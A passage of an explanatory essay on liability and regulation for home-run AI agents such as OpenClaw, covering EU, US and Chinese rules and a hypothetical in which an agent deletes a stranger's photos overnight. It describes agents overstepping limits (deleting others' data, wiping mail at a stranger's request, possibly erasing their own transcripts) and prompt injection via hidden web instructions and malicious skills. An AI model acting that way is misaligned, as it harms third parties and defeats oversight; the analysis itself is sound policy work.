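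The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, but the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive expressly covers software, and its preamble includes both software on a device and software used over the internet. Damage includes the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data are used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose records an agent wiped would need another legal basis.

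Under Article 2(2), the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a harness or a skill is therefore not liable under it. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells can be liable, including for defects in that code. According to the preamble, supply by a non-profit organisation is not normally commercial, so the exemption would probably cover a foundation such as the one planned for OpenClaw. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, unless the data are used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.

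An operator who builds an agent for private use is also outside the directive, because it defines putting a product into service as first using it in the course of a commercial activity. The new rules could therefore help a stranger bring a claim against a company in the supply chain, but not against the person who ran the agent.

### Laws for companies with $500 million

American laws on frontier AI, the most capable models, target the companies that train them. The Illinois law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An operator who spends $79 a month on a model is far below that threshold.

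California's SB 53, from 2025, uses the same revenue figure for its main duties and covers only developers who have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. An RTX 4090 running at full speed would need about 38,000 years to perform that many.

These thresholds are based on the developer's size, but an agent's power over other people's accounts depends on the access its operator grants. The attacker whom Amazon traced to more than 600 devices would have met neither threshold, and only ordinary criminal law applied. Legislators still had good reasons for the limits. Catastrophic abilities would presumably appear first in the largest models, and small developers can't afford the paperwork. Solo builders also benefit indirectly when the law makes their provider more careful.

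### Warnings in China

In March 2026, CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team, issued a warning about OpenClaw. *Chinese cybersecurity agency warns of risks in OpenClaw AI agent software* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency called the default security settings weak and warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent reveal system keys, that the agent could misread a command and delete e-mails, and that some add-ons stole keys or installed malware. The agency advised early adopters to review permissions, switch off unnecessary public access and tighten administrative controls, according to TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks*.

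At about the same time, Chinese state enterprises and agencies were warned not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, which cites Bloomberg. Only the headline calls this a ban. The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published guidelines against using administrator accounts, unofficial copies and skills that require passwords, and against disabling audit logs. The guidelines also list connections to messaging apps as a risk, although people usually talk to OpenClaw through such apps.

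The restriction applied to offices, which have administrators who can enforce it. Private users received advice, and none of these measures amounted to a review of people who run an agent at home. Some authorities were also encouraging the same software. Shenzhen's Longgang district was consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for OpenClaw applications, and a state research institute planned to start trials of trustworthiness standards for agents in late March.

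Chang (2026) reports in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* that CNCERT/CC issued another warning in June, about malicious skills that expose sensitive data or trick users into running cryptocurrency-mining software. Zheng and colleagues cite joint guidance from authorities in several countries, including Australia, that classed agent frameworks as critical attack vectors for 2026.

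### Voluntary standards in the United States

In February 2026, NIST announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which has three parts: voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. Its stated aims include safety, wider adoption, and American dominance of the technology.

Work on identity has gone furthest. In February, NCCoE asked in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how existing standards for logins and permissions could apply to agents, and received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity,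 traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, a person should step in when the stakes are higher, and the agent should leave a record it can't alter.

A typical home installation does poorly by this standard. Many operators lend the agent their own login, and OpenClaw stores its transcripts on a machine where the agent can run commands. The principles are meant for consumers as well as companies, but NIST conceded in an August 2026 blog post that consumer agents are the harder case. An online shop has little or no control over a visiting agent's identity, and may not be able to tell the agent from a human customer whose login it shares.

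NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't satisfy every principle. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December. Ten months after the initiative began, a practice guide with worked examples is still to come. The material published so far is useful reading for a solo builder but imposes no obligations.

### A stranger's photos, deleted overnight

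Suppose someone in the EU runs OpenClaw at home with its default settings and a hosted model. They ask the agent to free up space in the family's online photo albums, then go to bed. Overnight, the agent uses the operator's login and a free skill for the photo site to delete 2,000 pictures belonging to a stranger who once shared an album with the family. The site has no backup of them.

The stranger first has to find out what happened, but the site's log shows only the operator's account. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, warns that when an agent uses a person's credentials, its actions look exactly like that person's in every audit log.

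This is a serious obstacle to a claim against anyone except the operator, whose household the stranger can find from the log. To show that the skill or the model was at fault, the stranger would need the agent's transcript, which is on the operator's computer. Either the operator or the agent could delete it.

The stranger's claim against the operator would have to rely on national negligence law. A court would probably ask whether a reasonable person would have let an agent delete things unsupervised with a login that gave it access to other people's albums. OpenClaw's own warnings and the many published reports of accidents would count against the operator. The operator could reply that they used the standard settings, asked only about their own albums and had no reason to expect the agent to touch anyone else's.

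A person who runs an agent is unlikely to escape liability by blaming it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong information about fares. The case involved a company and its customer in Canada, so it is only a rough guide. Criminal law would probably not help someone harmed by an agent, because unauthorised access offences generally require intent.

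The new product liability rules would exclude the harness and the skill if both are free and non-commercial. The model is a commercial service and the photos are private data, so the stranger could try to claim against the provider. The stranger would have to show that the model was defective, although a court may presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The operator's carelessness would not reduce what the provider owes the stranger. The provider would argue that its model proposed a deletion and someone else's software carried it out.

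Even a successful claim might recover very little, because family photos have almost no market value. The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 that would have made some fault claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025. No court seems to have decided a case like this one. The stranger's best chance is probably a small claim against the operator, though the result is uncertain.

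### Who should answer for the damage?

Shapira and colleagues ask who was responsible when Ash, an agent, wiped its own mail set-up at a stranger's request. They list the stranger, the agent, its operator, the harness's developers and the model's provider as candidates, but don't choose among them. The answer, they say, depends on whether the question is how people assign blame, how they ought to, or how courts settle disputes. An agent has no money to pay damages, so the responsibility has to fall on people or companies. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a test under which the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost should pay for it.

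By that test, the operator is an obvious candidate. They chose to run the agent, they benefit from it, and a login limited to their own albums would have prevented the loss. In their defence, people without technical training can't foresee what an agent will do with a permission, and the experiments on supervisors found that even professionals approve most dangerous commands. This is a good reason not to blame an operator for missing one prompt among fifty, but a weaker excuse for someone who gave an agent permission to delete and then went to bed.

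A harness's developer can protect every installation at once by changing a default setting, but OpenClaw leaves both the sandbox and approval prompts off by default. Zheng and colleagues cite a test in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios.

However, the author of free software earns nothing from each copy and can't control what others do with it. Steinberger had also acknowledged that making an agent safe for everyone would take more work. If volunteers faced claims from every stranger, many would stop publishing, and outsiders would lose code they can now inspect. This argument is much weaker for a company that sells a packaged version and chooses its settings. The EU's distinction between volunteers and businesses therefore seems about right, though it leaves the stranger without a claim against the author of the most widely used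 harness.

The author of a malicious skill is clearly responsible for it, but is hard to hold to account, because people who upload malware rarely give their names and may live in a country where the victim can't sue them. The marketplace is easier to find, and it can scan uploads and remove them. An honest author's responsibility is more limited. A photo skill that deletes the pictures it is told to delete works correctly, and its author had no say in which pictures the model chose. The author would be at fault, though, if the skill failed to check which account an album belonged to and the author had promised in its description that it did.

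Providers have money, professional testers and income from every call. They can fix a fault in a model for all customers at once, which no operator can. But a provider can't tell who owns an album unless the context includes this, and it doesn't set the agent's permissions. If it had to pay for every accident, it would probably refuse more legitimate requests and examine private prompts more closely. Some operators would then move to local models, where no provider can intervene. It seems fairer to hold providers responsible for faults in the model that reasonable testing would have found.

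A court could accept more than one of these claims, finding both that the operator granted too much access and that a company sold them unsafe defaults. Shapira and colleagues suggest that everyone who builds or deploys agents should at least state what human oversight exists, what it can realistically achieve, and which failures remain possible. Such a statement would also show a court who had relied on whom.

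### Should hobby builders face review at all?

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules set beforehand. It considers who knows most about the risk, whether the person who causes harm can pay for it, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Two of Shavell's points favour rules for hobbyists. One person with an agent can cause more damage than they could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them too little. Victims may also never find out whose agent harmed them. The other two points favour leaving hobbyists alone until something goes wrong. An operator knows their own set-up better than an official would, and inspecting tens of thousands of installations, most of them private and constantly changing, would be very expensive.

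Open experimentation has also produced benefits. OpenClaw's developers added stop phrases just after Summer Yue wrote publicly about her inbox. Researchers could test the software in detail because anyone may install it on a small computer. A licence requirement would have slowed these people down, and criminals would have ignored it. Shea-Blymyer's argument that everyone learns from hobbyists' failures is a good one as long as the hobbyist suffers the harm, but the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list had not agreed to take part.

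American aviation rules offer a compromise by letting amateurs build their own aircraft but requiring an inspection before the first flight and early test hours away from densely populated areas. The comparison is imperfect because an agent is easier to hide than an aircraft, but it suggests that the duties should depend on who could get hurt. A person whose agent works only on copies of their own files needs no one's permission. An agent that can write to strangers, spend money or change shared records could reasonably need an identifiable operator and insurance, as a car does.

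Authorities could hardly go into people's homes to enforce a rule that every agent must be traceable to a responsible person. Websites, payment companies and model providers could enforce it by refusing agents that can't be traced, once identity standards of the kind NIST is developing exist. If an agent runs on a local model, only websites and payment companies could refuse it. They would also have to recognise it as an agent, which they can't do while it uses its operator's password.
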